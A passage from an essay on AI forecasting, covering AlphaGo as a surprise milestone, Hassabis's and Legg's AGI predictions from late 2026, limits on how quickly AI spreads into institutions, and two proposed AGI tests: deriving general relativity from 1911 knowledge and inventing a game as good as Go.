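If experts are much too cautious, the probability is almost exactly 1. Hearing that something came early then leaves the odds very nearly even.

Go falls somewhere in between. Researchers had treated it as the next great challenge since Deep Blue's win in 1997, so nobody picked it in hindsight for coming early. But people hold anniversaries for milestones that surprised them, and not for failures such as robots' inability to fold laundry.

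A quiet period can mislead people too. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argued that progress was too slow for AGI within ten years, because nothing comparable to AlphaGo had followed it in more than two. Its example of a real breakthrough was a system that could play many games well after training on one. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a few months later. Later models in that series gave AI much of its present breadth, though GPT-2 itself was not the kind of system the example described.

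The match did show that progress can outpace a trend set by small teams. A rich company entered a field of hobbyists and academics when neural networks had just become useful and chips were fast enough to run them. Anyone forecasting progress on another problem can ask whether similar resources could still move into it. Several of the world's richest companies are already competing to build AGI, so a surprise there would have to come from something other than a large company deciding to try.

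### The forecasts of late 2026

Two of DeepMind's founders now expect AGI soon, though they define it slightly differently. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Hassabis expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

In November, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, even if it can't match the greatest scientists or composers. Legg's date of 2027 and Hassabis's of 2029 could therefore both be right.

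Hassabis's forecast is bold by his own standard. In April 2026 he thought AI was nowhere near passing his test of inventing a game as good as Go. For his forecast to hold, AI would have to pass it within about three and a half years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are less interested in the date. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects spread. Someone could accept Legg's 65% and still agree with them, because they dispute the assumption that an AI able to do a job will therefore be used to do it.

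AI's effects can spread quickly when there are few obstacles, as they did in Go. Professionals' opening moves improved sharply soon after strong programs became available. A player could download a program and try its ideas that evening, risking only a lost game. A hospital, however, has to consider safety rules, legal liability and staff who must change how they work. The date of AlphaGo's arrival is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI would change a hospital, even if it were a good guide to what AI will be able to do.

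### Two tests for AGI

Forecasts like these are easier to judge if people agree on a test beforehand. Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory Einstein completed in 1915 that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

#### Running the 1911 test

The first problem would be keeping later knowledge out of the training data. Old books have modern prefaces, and libraries record some dates wrongly. The examiners could check for leaks by asking the finished system about the First World War. Another risk is that their question could give away the answer. "Is space curved?" would be far too strong a hint. Even "find a theory of gravity that fits special relativity" would reveal which problem was worth solving, which Einstein had to decide for himself.

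The system would start with a lot of help in any case. By 1911 Einstein had already published his idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need.

Scoring would be fairly easy because the answer is known. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity gives that figure. An unsuccessful theory that Einstein worked on in 1913 gave only 18, so a system that produced a similar theory might get partial credit. The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a better check, because Einstein's 1911 estimate was about half the correct value and nobody had measured it. The system could neither copy the right number nor adjust its theory to fit.

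The examiners should make the system commit to one theory. If it proposed ten thousand and they picked out general relativity, they would have done part of the discovery themselves.

A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern language model, so the system might fail because it had too little training data. Examiners could check this by training a second system of the same design on an equally small amount of modern text. If that system couldn't do advanced physics either, the first system's failure would be weak evidence about AI's ability to make discoveries. A success would be impressive, but it would be only one discovery, and examiners could repeat the test with a cut-off before quantum mechanics or another major theory. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, so passing the test requires much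 more ability than Legg's Minimal AGI does.

#### Judging a new game

Inventing a game as good as Go is harder to score because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Examiners could run a blind trial in which the system and a group of professional designers each submit one game. They would assign players to the games at random, without telling them who had invented each one.

Programs trained by self-play could quickly test whether one side always wins a new game or a simple trick ruins it. The game's depth could be compared with that of Go, where about 38 handicap stones separate a complete beginner from a top professional, if each amateur grade counts as one stone. A new game with only five such steps would be much shallower.

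Finding out whether people love the game would take longer. The examiners could count how many players were still playing after a year and compare that number with the numbers for the human designers' games. But Hassabis also wants a game that takes several lifetimes to master, and no trial could confirm that by 2029.
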